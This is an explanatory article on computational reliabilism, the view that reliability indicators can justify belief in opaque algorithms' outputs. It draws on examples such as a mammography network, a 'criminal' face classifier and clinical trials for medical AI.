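# Computational Reliabilism: Can Assurance of an Opaque Model Replace Explanation?

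## Opaque algorithms and the question of justified belief

Computational reliabilism is a position in the philosophy of science about when people are justified in believing an algorithm's output. Its main developer is Juan M. Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology. It holds that such a belief can be justified even if nobody can trace how the algorithm reached the output, provided that people built, tested and used the algorithm in ways that make it reliable. Durán first worked out the position for computer simulations, and it now also covers machine learning. Critics object that a record of reliable results does not adequately replace knowing why a system gave a particular result.

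Suppose a woman has a routine breast scan, and the hospital's software marks a small area of the image as cancerous. The software is a neural network with several million numbers (its weights) that were set by training on old scans, and it performs some ten billion multiplications to get from the image to the mark. The radiologist looks at the area and sees nothing she would have flagged. Nobody at the hospital or the company that sells the software can tell her what produced the mark. What would justify the radiologist in believing that the area is cancerous?

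She might try to find out which features of the image led to the mark and judge whether such features indicate cancer. Or she might check how often the network's marks have been right when a biopsy followed, without examining how the network works. The dispute over computational reliabilism is largely about whether the second approach can replace the first in justifying her belief.

### What makes a process opaque

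Philosophers call the radiologist's predicament epistemic opacity. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives the usual definition, originally for simulations. A process is opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, every epistemically relevant element of it. An element is epistemically relevant, roughly, if it matters for justifying the result. Opacity is therefore relative to a person and a time. A program can be clear to its author but opaque to its users, and it can become opaque to the author too if they forget how it works.

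Humphreys left it to the kind of process to settle which elements are relevant, and illustrated the point with mathematical proof, where one reader may count a step as a needed part of the justification and another may find it trivial enough to drop. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, draws more out of the comparison. Mathematicians can survey a proof, meaning that they can go through it and check the steps, and on Durán's reading this is how they justify the theorem. Nobody can do the same for the run of a large algorithm. (The point about surveying is Durán's gloss. Humphreys's own remark about proofs concerns only which steps count.)

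*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) distinguishes two requirements for surveying a process. A person needs access to the steps, and she needs to be able to check them in a finite time. A computer may generate and discard steps faster than anyone can take them in, so no one has access to them. Even someone with a complete printout may be unable to check it. The paper's example of a process that is not opaque is a program that prints "hello world", written in machine code by someone who already understands the processor's circuits and can therefore justify every step. Most programs that people care about are far too complex for anyone to do this.

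Humphreys also defined a stronger condition, essential epistemic opacity, in which X's own nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. Durán and Formanek read "impossible" in the everyday way, as beyond what people can do with finite time and finite minds. The network is essentially opaque in this sense, because a person doing one multiplication a second would need about 317 years without sleep to work through all ten billion. If only logical contradictions counted as impossible, the network would not be essentially opaque to anyone. Humphreys seems to have intended the everyday reading, since he called it "a philosophical fantasy" to suppose that people could, in principle, work out everything in a simulation without a computer. Teamwork does not remove the limit, because no group of people could reproduce the computations in most simulations. In large scientific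 collaborations, by contrast, no one member understands everything, but the members can divide the checking among themselves.

Public argument about "black boxes" often confuses this problem with secrecy. If the company treats its code and weights as a trade secret, the radiologist has no access to them, but the company's engineers do, and a contract or a court order could give it to her. If the company published everything, she would have several million numbers but would be no closer to following how the model turned this image into that mark, because disclosure does not make the model less complex.

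Durán and Formanek discuss a critic, Julian Newman, who thought better engineering could solve the problem of complexity. He held that well-designed software comes in modules that people can inspect and correct, and that opacity is a symptom of bad practice. They answered that good practice also creates opacity, because programmers deliberately hide the details of one level from people working at another. Newman's remedy looks even weaker for a trained network, since no programmer laid out its weights in modules. Smart, James and colleagues (2020) write in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* that machine-learning practitioners find a good arrangement by trial and error and often cannot tell afterwards why it worked best.

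Beisbart (2021) considers the definition too narrow, because the number of computations is only part of what makes a method opaque, and proposes to understand opacity as a method's disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. The scan example supports this view. Someone who checked all ten billion multiplications would know that the computer had made no arithmetic errors, but might still have no idea why the network classified this patch of tissue as cancerous. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees. This also seems right, because the network is less opaque to a radiologist who knows what sort of scans it learned from than to one who does not.

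### Justification and reliability

If justified belief required surveying the process behind it, nobody could justifiably believe the mark on the scan or the result of almost any large simulation. Durán and Formanek treat this as a sceptical challenge and answer it with a theory of justification that does not require such a survey.

A justified belief is one that is proper to hold, whether or not it turns out true. A true belief can also be unjustified. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) imagines a man called Nelson who believes a very complex mathematical truth because of utterly confused reasoning. His belief could not have been false, since mathematical truths are necessary, but it is still unjustified. Goldman attributes this to what caused the belief. On his account, perception, memory and good reasoning produce justified beliefs because they are mostly right, whereas wishful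 thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation produce unjustified ones because they are often wrong.

This is process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. If a process yields T true beliefs and F false ones over the relevant range of situations, its reliability is

T / (T + F)

and the belief is justified when this ratio is high enough. How high? Goldman declined to say, on the ground that the ordinary concept of justification is vague here and a theory of it should be too. He was also content to leave open whether T and F count what actually happens in the long run or what would happen in realistic circumstances. He did insist that the ratio can fall short of 1. A reliable process sometimes errs, and so a justified belief can be false. If the network is reliable enough, the radiologist may be justified in believing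 that the area is cancerous even if the biopsy then comes back clear.

Justification also comes in degrees on this account. Someone who sees a mountain goat from thirty yards away has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it from far away, because distant glimpses mislead more often. The ratio belongs to a *type* of process, since a single event has no frequency. Conee and Feldman argue in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* that it is hard to say which type a given belief falls under.

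Goldman would not have applied his theory to a scanner without further argument. He restricted the relevant processes to events inside the believer's nervous system (with some hesitation, he wrote), because he took justification to depend on how well a person handles the information that reaches her. The network is outside the radiologist's head. Durán and Formanek extend the theory by letting the computation itself be the reliable process, so that a researcher's belief in a simulation's result is justified when the simulation is reliable. This extension is natural, but it makes the belief's justification depend on a computation that the believer did not and could not have performed.

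An example from the philosopher Richard Feldman, which Smart and colleagues apply to machine learning, shows why people find reliabilism attractive. A novice and an expert bird-watcher see a bird land on a branch, and both correctly believe that it is a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, while the expert matches what she sees against the many birds she remembers. Because her method is reliable, only her belief is justified. Yet she could not describe the mental and neural steps that led her to the name, and if pressed she might say only that she is an expert on birds. Smart and colleagues then replace the expert with a trained bird classifier. Nobody can say exactly which features of a photograph led to its answer, but it is highly accurate on pictures like those it was trained on, and they think that is enough to justify believing the answer.

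The example shows that people can have justified beliefs without being able to describe the process that produced them, but whether it favours reliabilism over its rivals is less clear. The expert knows what flycatchers look like and knows that she has identified birds correctly for years. She has these reasons in mind or could recall them. Someone who thinks justification depends on reasons can therefore agree that the expert is justified and the novice is not.

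### Whether the believer needs access to the grounds

This is the disagreement between externalists and internalists. Externalists hold that the process that produces a belief need only be reliable, even if the believer doesn't know that it is. Internalists hold that the believer must have access to the grounds of her belief, or be able to get it by reflection. Goldman, an externalist, thought a person can have a justified belief without knowing that it is justified, as when she has long forgotten the good evidence on which she formed it. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "justification". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* notes, the word suggests being able to give reasons, but it can also be used for whatever ties a belief firmly enough to the truth.

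*Reliabilism and Its Rivals* (Beddor, 2026) retells the best-known case against externalism, Laurence BonJour's story of Norman, a clairvoyant whose hunches are always correct. Norman has never checked his hunches and has no evidence for or against his having this power. One morning he has a hunch that the president is in New York, and he believes it. Simple process reliabilism implies that his belief is justified, but BonJour found it irrational because, from Norman's perspective, it is no better than an unfounded hunch. In a converse case, a demon feeds Renée illusions. Her senses are thoroughly unreliable, yet many people judge that she is justified in believing that there is a tree in front of her, because everything seems to her just as it would to someone looking at a real one.

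Both cases have counterparts in the hospital. If the hospital switches on an excellent network that nobody has tested, a radiologist who believes its marks is in Norman's position. If the network is poor but the company has faked a convincing validation study, which she has read carefully, she is in something like Renée's position. An externalist who keeps to the simple theory has to approve of her belief in the first case and disapprove of it in the second. Most people who run hospitals would want the opposite, or would at least want to criticise the radiologist who never asked whether the network had been tested.

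Durán and Formanek also feel this pull, and they depart from Goldman because of it. They do not require a researcher to know the steps of the computation, but if she relies on some method of checking it, she must have reasons for thinking that method reliable. Computational reliabilism therefore needs reliability indicators, the methods and practices (validation and expert review among them) that count in favour of an algorithm's reliability. The view is externalist about the workings of the algorithm and closer to internalism about the evidence for trusting it.

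Durán's use of "internal" and "external" can be confused with the older distinction between internalism and externalism. Durán calls a justification internal to the algorithm when it appeals to the functions and values that produced the output, and external when it appeals to anything else. This distinction is about where the evidence comes from, while the older one is about what the believer must have access to. A radiologist who has read an honest validation study has grounds that are external to the algorithm but accessible to her, so an internalist need not object.

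Three more terms mark out what she might ask for:

- **Transparency** is access to the inner workings of an algorithm and to how they lead to an output.
- **Explanation** is an account of why the system gave a particular output, in terms a person can follow. "The mark responds to the ragged edge of this mass" would be one, if it were true.
- **Assurance** is evidence that the system performs well enough for a stated use, obtained without tracing how it reached each output. A comparison of the network's marks with biopsy results from several thousand earlier patients would be assurance for use on patients like them.

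### Adopting, believing and giving reasons

Whether assurance is enough depends on which question someone is trying to answer, and people who argue about opaque algorithms are often trying to answer different ones.

The hospital's managers have to decide whether to adopt the system for thousands of patients. They weigh the cancers it finds against its false alarms, its costs and the performance of the alternatives. The decision doesn't depend on any single scan, so they can choose well without forming a belief about a particular woman.

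The radiologist has to decide what to believe about the scan in front of her. She may agree that the hospital was right to buy the system and still doubt its mark on this scan, for example because the patient moved and blurred the image, and the validation study used only sharp images. She may also have good reason to act on the mark without believing it. A one-in-ten chance of cancer is easily high enough to justify a biopsy, even though it is far too low to justify believing that the area is cancerous.

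A patient may also be owed reasons. Her claim, if she has one, is about how other people ought to treat her, and she does not lose it merely because the software was right. Smart and colleagues build their paper on the difference between believing an opaque model's output and using it to decide what happens to someone. They accept that reliability can justify the belief but deny that it can, by itself, morally justify the use. Their main example is COMPAS, a system that scores how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. COMPAS gives the prisoner no way to raise extenuating circumstances, and a statistical generalisation about ten thousand others does not explain why this prisoner is likely to be rearrested. However accurate the score, they want the prisoner to be able to contest it and a human being to answer for it.

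## Computational reliabilism: justifying outputs from outside the algorithm

Durán and Formanek state computational reliabilism as a rule about simulations. A person who comes to believe a claim because of a reliable simulation is justified in believing it. The claim must be about the simulation's results, but it can be narrow (the Arctic warms as theory predicted) or broad (these results are accurate enough for their intended use).

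Computational reliabilism depends almost entirely on what "reliable" means. For Durán and Formanek, a simulation is reliable if it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They use Goldman's example of an espresso machine to explain why reliability matters. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck and no guide to tomorrow's. People can benefit from a reliable machine without taking it apart, but they need some way to tell it from an unreliable one.

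### Four sources of reliability

Durán and Formanek offer four kinds of evidence. The strongest, in their view, is verification and validation. Verifying a simulation means checking that the program correctly solves its mathematical model. Validating it means checking that the results match real-world measurements closely enough for the purpose at hand. A program can pass verification but fail validation if it correctly solves the wrong equations.

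Robustness analysis means building several different models and seeing whether they agree. If they do, the shared result is less likely to come from a simplification found in only one of them. Durán and Formanek give the example of two models of an epidemic in Italy, one that simulated individual people and one that divided the population into map cells linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak and differed by 5 to 10% on how many people it would affect. Durán and Formanek think this agreement gives good reason to believe the predicted timing. It gives some reason, but models can also agree because they share a mistake, and these two started from identical initial conditions.

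The third source is a history of successful and failed implementations. Someone who simulates a communication network may lay it out as a ring or a star, and can draw on a record of how each layout has performed. Durán and Formanek acknowledge that this record can be misleading when a technique is applied in a new field.

The last source is expert knowledge. Experts choose a simulation's assumptions and judge whether its results fall in a believable range. Durán and Formanek call this a rather weak source on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic. But they note that climate scientists have to rely on it heavily, since data for validation are scarce. The ranking of the sources therefore varies by field, and they say they cannot measure how much reliability any one source confers.

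This evidence is not part of the basic rule. It enters the theory because Durán and Formanek also require a researcher to have reasons for trusting her methods of checking. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, call the theory a hybrid because of this requirement.

The demand leads to a chain of further demands. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated begins by scattering households at random. If the program's random-number generator is faulty, the results are worthless however well the rest of the code works. Someone therefore needs grounds for trusting the generator, and then for trusting the tests of the generator. Durán and Formanek say they can't tell us where this chain ends.

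### From simulations to medicine

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medical AI. They imagine "dose-AI", an opaque system that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that staff are justified in believing a dose is right if the system gets doses right most of the time. They keep the four sources but put the most weight on expert knowledge, partly because much of what goes into a medical decision does not follow from any formal theory.

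They also point out that one system can be more reliable in one hospital than in another. Their example is Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, which did not transfer well from the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to a hospital in Copenhagen. Durán later added that only a fraction of its outputs in Denmark and South Korea matched the local clinicians' best judgement. (A mismatch with local doctors is not by itself an error, since the doctors could be wrong. But it does mean that the New York record could not simply vouch for the system elsewhere.)

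Like Smart and colleagues, Durán and Jongsma separate believing an output from acting on it. Suppose an algorithm finds that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some physicians would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because the side effects of antibiotics are hard to defend if the baby was never going to fall ill. Both groups can believe the algorithm completely. Its reliability doesn't settle which group is acting well, and Durán and Jongsma leave that to deliberation among physicians and families.

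### The general theory

Durán (2026) gives the fullest statement of computational reliabilism in *Beyond Transparency*, which extends the theory from simulations to algorithms in general and contrasts it with its main rival, transparency. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* describes computational reliabilism as a major contender, though much less known than transparency. Under transparency, as Durán defines it, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm arrived at it, and she has reasons to believe that the algorithm did arrive at it that way. Under computational reliabilism, she is justified if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated the output. Such a system produces true or scientifically valid outputs most of the time, and to achieve this its makers must have specified, coded, implemented and maintained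 it in line with a range of reliability indicators.

The 2018 rule used "if", and this one uses "if and only if", which is too strong. If an unreliable network marks an area of a scan as cancerous and a biopsy then confirms the cancer, the radiologist is justified in believing that the area is cancerous. Under the definition, however, she isn't, because an unreliable system generated the output. Durán calls the definition provisional, and it can easily be repaired by limiting it to beliefs based on the output alone.

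Durán also changed what "reliable" means. *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, an earlier, unpublished version of the theory, called it a frequentist approach. On that version, failures that persist over time lower an algorithm's relative frequency of good results until it counts as unreliable. In the 2026 chapter, Durán instead follows the philosopher William Alston in treating reliability as a propensity, so a method is reliable if it *would* usually give good results over an appropriate range of cases, whether or not those cases ever come up. If the hospital's network has read 500 scans and got 480 right, its frequency of success is 96%. Its propensity also depends on how it would do on scans it has not read, such as those from the scanner the hospital is about to buy.

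Durán says that the difference between frequency and propensity is unproblematic for the chapter's purposes, but it seems to matter more than that. If reliability were only a matter of past frequency, counting successes would be enough to assess it. Expert review and background theory belong in the assessment because they bear on cases that nobody has counted yet. The drawback of treating reliability as a propensity is that nobody can observe a propensity directly, and someone has to say which range of cases is "appropriate".

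### Three types of indicator

The four sources of 2018 have grown into three families of indicators.

One family of indicators, technical performance, covers how developers collected the data, chose the architecture, handled errors, and tested the system, ideally on data unlike those it learned from. It includes validation as well as warning signs. The Therac-25, for example, was a radiation therapy machine whose faulty software gave patients massive overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no back-up mechanism to protect patients from a bug. Durán counts each of these as an indicator of unreliability.

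A second family concerns scientific practice, meaning the concepts, theories and expertise that go into a system. Durán's favourite example is BenevolentAI, a system for searching the biomedical literature and related data. In 2020 a team led by Peter Richardson used it to identify baricitinib, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. The system organises what it finds into a knowledge graph, a network of links between diseases, genes and drugs. The graph showed that baricitinib inhibits a protein connected with the virus's entry into cells, and that it also acts on signalling pathways that some rival drugs do not affect. Durán thinks the system's outputs are better justified because established biology is built into it.

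Durán imagines a twin of BenevolentAI, BenevolentAI\*, which has no built-in biological knowledge and proposes a drug by finding patterns in data. He calls this "just a bunch of data analysis". He argues that researchers should not take the twin's suggestion at face value, but could come to believe it after fitting it into what they know about the disease and running clinical trials.

The remaining family is social scrutiny. After Richardson's team announced baricitinib, other researchers objected that the drug could weaken the body's antiviral defences and might harm patients whose immune systems were already impaired. Richardson's team largely accepted this and narrowed the conditions under which they relied on the system's output. Durán says they also used the debate to add new functions to the algorithm. He treats the exchange as part of what made the system reliable, since it settled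 which errors researchers in the field would tolerate and how much evidence they wanted.

A debate can make an algorithm more reliable if its developers respond by improving the code. Even if the code stays the same, an objection can change what people are prepared to conclude from the output. This can raise the share of true beliefs, provided that the process includes the people who interpret the output. Durán intends to include them, and uses "algorithmic systems" to mean the program and its social surroundings. It follows, though he draws this consequence only in part, that the radiologist's belief may come from a reliable process at a hospital that follows the debates and from an unreliable one at a hospital that doesn't, even though both run the same software.

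### The case against transparency

Durán gives two arguments that transparency cannot justify an algorithm's output. The simpler one is that seeing how the algorithm computed an output does not show that the output is true. Even a complete check of a network's arithmetic would show only that the computer had applied the weights correctly, and bad weights produce bad answers. The second argument is that it is circular to use a network's functions to justify what those same functions produced.

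This works against the position that Durán defines, on which knowing the path is enough, but it is doubtful that many people hold that position. Those who ask for transparency usually want to see the path so that they can judge whether it is a good one. Durán himself discusses elsewhere a classifier that was meant to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the snow in the background. Someone who learns that the snow produced the answer "wolf" concludes that she has no reason to think the animal is a wolf. Her knowledge of the path, together with what she knows about wolves, has removed a justification, and such knowledge can presumably also support one. Durán grants something close to this in a footnote, saying that a defender of explanation tools could use them to find out whether a network had ignored the scientifically relevant features of a picture.

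Durán and Jongsma develop the other argument, a regress, in detail. Suppose an opaque algorithm A classifies skin lesions. To make A transparent, someone builds a second algorithm P, which describes how A's results depend on the size, shape and colour of a mole. LIME, a well-known tool of this kind, explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model that imitates the opaque one for similar cases. If the opaque model has diagnosed a patient with flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. But P might leave out variables that mattered to A, or group cases in a biased way. For all the user knows, P is as opaque as A. If she needs transparency before she may trust A, she also needs it before she may trust P, so adding P only moves the problem from A to P.

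The regress doesn't affect every form of transparency. A short list of decision rules that a physician can read and apply by hand needs no second algorithm to interpret it. The regress is also a weaker argument for reliabilism than it may seem, because Durán and Formanek had already found one in their own theory, where each method of checking needs a reason for trusting it. Reliabilists stop asking for further reasons when the checks are good enough, and a user of LIME can do the same by testing whether the simple model predicts what A does on similar patients.

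Still, that test of LIME is itself a test of reliability, done by comparing outputs without tracing how either algorithm works. An explanation from a separate tool therefore cannot replace evidence of reliability, because no one should believe the explanation without such evidence.

### The classifier of "criminal" faces

Durán's main illustration is a neural network that sorted photographs of men into criminals and non-criminals. Although it scored very well, Durán argues that nobody should believe it. Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, defend the study and reprint it.

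They had 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, of whom 730 were criminals (convicted or wanted) and 1,126 were not. They trained four kinds of classifier and tested each on photographs held back from training. The best, a convolutional neural network (the standard type for images at the time), classified 89.51% of the photographs correctly. Labelling every man a non-criminal would have been correct 61% of the time.

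Durán gives a higher figure. He reports an accuracy of 0.9540 and takes it to mean that the network classified faces correctly about 95% of the time. But 0.9540 is the network's AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, and this measures something else. The network gives each photograph a score, and a threshold then turns scores into verdicts. AUC ignores the threshold and measures only how well the scores rank the photographs:

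AUC = P(a random criminal's photograph scores higher than a random non-criminal's)

with ties counting as half. So if one picks a photograph at random from each group, there is about a 95% chance that the criminal's has the higher score. This can be true of a classifier that makes many mistakes. If every criminal scored 0.4 and every non-criminal 0.3, the AUC would be a perfect 1, but with a threshold of 0.5 the classifier would not flag a single criminal. On Wu and Zhang's photographs the difference is between roughly 85 wrong verdicts, as Durán's reading implies, and the 195 or so implied by the accuracy they reported.

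(There is a smaller slip too. Durán writes that Wu and Zhang modified the network's architecture and kept the same accuracy, which would suggest an additional test. They wrote that they retrained an existing network, AlexNet, while retaining its architecture. Durán's earlier manuscript has this right.)

Neither correction justifies the classifier, and its accuracy of almost 90% still needs explaining. Wu and Zhang tried to rule out overfitting, in which a model memorises chance patterns in its training data. When they retrained the classifiers with the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" assigned at random, accuracy fell to 48%, no better than chance. They concluded that only a real difference between the two groups of photographs could explain the original result.

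That much is probably right, but the difference need not be related to crime. The criminals' photographs came from police sources. Wu and Zhang had collected the others from the internet, and most of those were portraits commissioned by companies and law firms for their websites. In *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) point out that any consistent difference between the sources would match the labels perfectly, and that a neural network will pick it up. Such a feature is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the right answer in the test data but has no proper connection with it. The random-label test could not have exposed a shortcut, because shuffling the labels breaks their link with the source of the photographs as well as with crime.

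Wu and Zhang tried to remove traces of the cameras by cropping the pictures to the face, converting them to grey and evening out the tones. In one test they also added visible noise, and the network still scored 76.88%. None of these steps would remove a difference in the faces themselves, such as the more relaxed expression of a man posing for his firm's website. Wu and Zhang conceded that they had not controlled for such faint expressions or for social class, and they guessed that controlling for class would lower accuracy.

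Bowyer and colleagues showed that a shortcut can easily produce such figures. They trained a much simpler classifier to distinguish police mugshots from photographs in a public collection of faces, with 1,721 images of each, and it classified 95.86% of the held-back images correctly. Then they gave it 689 faces from a third collection, of people who had almost certainly never been convicted, and it classified 63% of them as criminals. This shows that an accuracy above 95% is no evidence against a shortcut when the two classes come from different sources. It does not prove that Wu and Zhang's network used one, because Bowyer and colleagues did not have the photographs from that study.

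Even at face value, the figures would not justify believing a "criminal" verdict about a man in the street. Wu and Zhang made this point themselves, to calm journalists. They assumed that the network flags 89% of criminals and 7% of other men, and that 0.36% of the population are criminals. By Bayes' rule,

P(criminal | flagged) = (0.89 × 0.0036) / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 0.044

so only about four flagged men in a hundred would be criminals. (The 89% looks like the overall accuracy put in the wrong place. With a 7% false-alarm rate, the reported accuracy implies that the network caught about 84% of the criminals, which hardly changes the answer.) In the original set of photographs, where 39% of the men were criminals, the same assumptions make about 89 flags in a hundred correct. For the verdict "criminal", then, the ratio T / (T + F) falls from 0.89 to 0.04 without any change to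 the network. All that has changed is the range of evaluation, the set of cases over which one counts true and false results.

### Why the theory rejects the classifier

Durán instead holds that Wu and Zhang had good technical indicators but lacked the scientific ones. What counts as a crime depends on law and social conditions, but the network, which he calls just a bunch of data analysis, incorporated no concept of criminality, no psychology and no sociology.

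A thought experiment from Bowyer and colleagues supports him. A man is photographed before he has ever thought of committing a crime, after he has planned one, after he has committed it, in prison, and after his release. If only the later pictures should be labelled "criminal", then a thought, an act or a court's verdict must have changed his face. If all five should, then he was born a criminal and his face shows it. Nobody has good grounds for believing either, so there is no correct answer for a face classifier to give.

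Durán goes further and writes that Wu and Zhang would have no justification regardless of how accurate their algorithm was. Taken literally, this conflicts with reliabilism. If a network identified criminals correctly in nearly every case it could meet, a reliabilist would have to say that it justified belief, with or without a theory of crime, just as the expert bird-watcher's eye does. Likewise, if BenevolentAI\*'s suggestions would turn out right as often as BenevolentAI's, the two systems are equally reliable, and the built-in biology makes no difference.

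Durán could keep both his verdict and his theory if he means that no accuracy *measured on such photographs* would be enough. Reliability is a propensity to give correct results across an appropriate range of cases, and what people know about crime and faces gives strong reason to expect the network to fail outside the original set. Scientific indicators would then matter as evidence about untested cases, not as a separate ingredient of justification. This seems the better version of the theory, but it makes the indicators less special than Durán suggests, because better testing can supply the same evidence. Bowyer and colleagues exposed the flaw in their own classifier by testing it on a third collection of faces, and they didn't need to draw on criminology or inspect its internal workings to do so.

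The case also fails to support Durán's conclusion that transparency does not help. He presents Wu and Zhang's appeal to their AUC as a justification from inside the algorithm. But anyone can compute an AUC from scores and correct labels without access to the network's weights, so by Durán's own distinction it is external evidence. When he returns to the case to answer an objection about rare serious errors, Durán does treat the network's accuracy as a technical indicator, and calls it the incorrect one to rely on. So a thin record of performance failed here, and performance records are the kind of evidence that reliabilists use.

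### Weights, conflicts and a way back for transparency

For the face classifier, technical and scientific indicators conflicted, and Durán gave more weight to the scientific ones. That may not always be right. The developers of the network that reads breast scans trained it on old scans with the correct answers, without giving it a theory of tumours. If years of biopsies have since confirmed its marks, it too has strong performance and little built-in science, but most people would give more weight to its performance.

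The theory has no rule for deciding between such cases. Durán acknowledges that he does not fully settle how to weigh or order the indicators, or how to resolve conflicts between them. His remarks on their role are in tension. He calls both technical performance and the scientific indicators necessary, but also holds that no single indicator is all-or-nothing, and he allows that a system with no science built in can still justify belief if the relevant community later assesses its outputs. The theory also sets no threshold, and Schmidt and Blatt complain that "most of the time" could mean 51% or 99.9%. Two people could therefore apply the theory correctly to the same network and reach opposite conclusions.

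Durán replies that scientists manage without such a formula too. Confidence in a microscope rests on the optics behind it, the skill of the person using it and a community able to judge what she reports, and nobody has a formula for combining these. This is a fair reply to someone who expects a philosopher to supply one, but it is less help to a hospital that has to decide whether to rely on a particular network. People can often use the theory to work out what to examine, but not what to conclude from it.

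The scientific indicators raise a harder problem, because applying them requires knowing which concepts a system embodies. This is easy with BenevolentAI, since its developers designed the knowledge graph and can describe it. But Durán's chapter presents the graph as an example of how to make BenevolentAI transparent, by looking inside the algorithm, and a few pages later uses it as part of the external case for the algorithm's reliability.

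The difficulty is worse with a trained network. Nobody put the concepts in, so no documentation can list them. If the hospital wants to know whether its network responds to the ragged edge of a mass or to some mark left by the scanner, somebody has to examine the network or systematically alter the images and see how the output changes. The second method stays outside the algorithm, but its purpose is to find out what happens inside. Wu and Zhang did something similar when they looked for the facial features that best separated their two groups. They found the curve of the upper lip, the distance between the inner corners of the eyes, and the angle from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth. A faint smile would change at least two of these, which is a reason to suspect that the classifiers had learned to recognise expressions.

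In 2021, Durán and Jongsma proposed adding transparency to the list of reliability indicators, calling it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that an opaque algorithm is reliable. This is hard to reconcile with their claim in the same paper that computational reliabilism does not require transparency, and they leave the relation between the two for later work. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, questions whether the theory can justify reliance on machine learning at all.

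A defender can concede part of this and keep the main claim. We can learn what a network with millions of weights responds to in general, even though we cannot trace how it reached a particular output. That general knowledge could count as another reliability indicator, alongside validation and expert review. The radiologist would then need reason to think someone had checked what the network generally responds to, but she would not need to know what it responded to in this woman's scan.

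## The argument from medicine: trials in place of explanations

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century and are still uncertain why it helps. The philosopher Alex John London used both examples in 2019 to argue that hospitals should not insist on explanations from opaque algorithms. Doctors often have good evidence that a treatment works but little idea why. They can rely on such treatments because researchers test them on patients, and London thinks researchers can test software in much the same way.

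In London's other examples, plausible explanations made harmful treatments look better than they were. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because more of these people were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

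This argument concerns fields in which people know little about causes. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand, and London thinks it reasonable to expect that of them. Doctors usually can't do the equivalent. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses may be unable to say why she chose that adjustment, and the reasons she gives afterwards may be rationalisations. London called a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice". A hospital that rejects an opaque network may end up relying on a clinician who is also opaque and misses more cancers.

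That is true only if the simpler model is less accurate. If a hospital can get a model that people can follow and that finds just as many cancers, choosing it leads to no extra deaths. London's essay doesn't establish how often hospitals have to choose between accuracy and a model people can follow.

London also discusses a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and ranked patients with asthma as safer than others. They did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Using the score to decide who needed intensive care would have put them in danger. London argues that the network was right about the risk under the care patients normally received, but that nobody had validated it for deciding who should get intensive care. This seems correct, but it supports trials less than London suggests. A trial of the network as a triage tool could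 have exposed the problem by harming people with asthma, whereas someone who could see how the model treated asthma might have spotted it beforehand.

Still, London asks for far more than a good accuracy score. Developers should state what each system is for, as drug makers do for each drug, and test it on data from varied settings. Researchers should then compare it with standard care in trials that measure outcomes patients care about, and hospitals should keep auditing it. *The AI/ML Wars* (2022) describes a similar proposal, made by Babic and colleagues in 2021, to rely on well-designed clinical trials rather than explanations of black boxes when the medical stakes are high.

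### Why a trial needs no mechanism

Suppose researchers want to know whether a pill cures headaches. For each patient, let Y(1) be 1 if her headache would go away within an hour of taking the pill and 0 if it wouldn't, and define Y(0) the same way for a dummy pill. The pill's effect on her is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this effect, because she takes only one of the two pills.

Comparing people who chose the pill with people who didn't would be misleading, since those with the worst headaches may be keenest to take it. If a coin toss decides who gets the pill, the severity of a headache can't influence the choice, and neither can anything else about the patient, including things that nobody has thought to measure. The two groups then differ only by chance, apart from the pill, and so

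average Y with the pill − average Y with the dummy ≈ average of [Y(1) − Y(0)]

The approximation improves as the groups grow, and a confidence interval indicates how far off it might be by chance. This reasoning doesn't depend on how the pill works, so it also applies when the treatment is a neural network and the outcome is whether a radiologist finds a cancer.

The trial estimates the treatment's average effect on the people who took part, when treated as the researchers treated them. Applying the result to other people or to a different way of using the treatment requires further argument.

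### A research strategy from drug development

Ratti and Zuchowski (2025), in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, accept the comparison with medicine but object to a quick argument based on it. In that argument, drug research and machine learning are alike because both find associations without establishing causes, both use little theory, and both are opaque. Since randomised trials establish reliability in drug research, they should also do so in machine learning. This reasoning has the same form as an eighteenth-century argument that other planets may have life because they resemble Earth in several ways.

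The three features don't explain why trials work for drugs. Trials turned out to work despite them, so finding the same features in machine learning doesn't guarantee that trials will work there. Ratti and Zuchowski prefer to treat the comparison as a source of research strategies. Their example is the physicist George Gamow, who after 1953 approached the relation between DNA and proteins as a problem of translating between a four-letter code and a twenty-letter one. The comparison with codes gave biologists an approach to try, though it didn't prove anything about cells.

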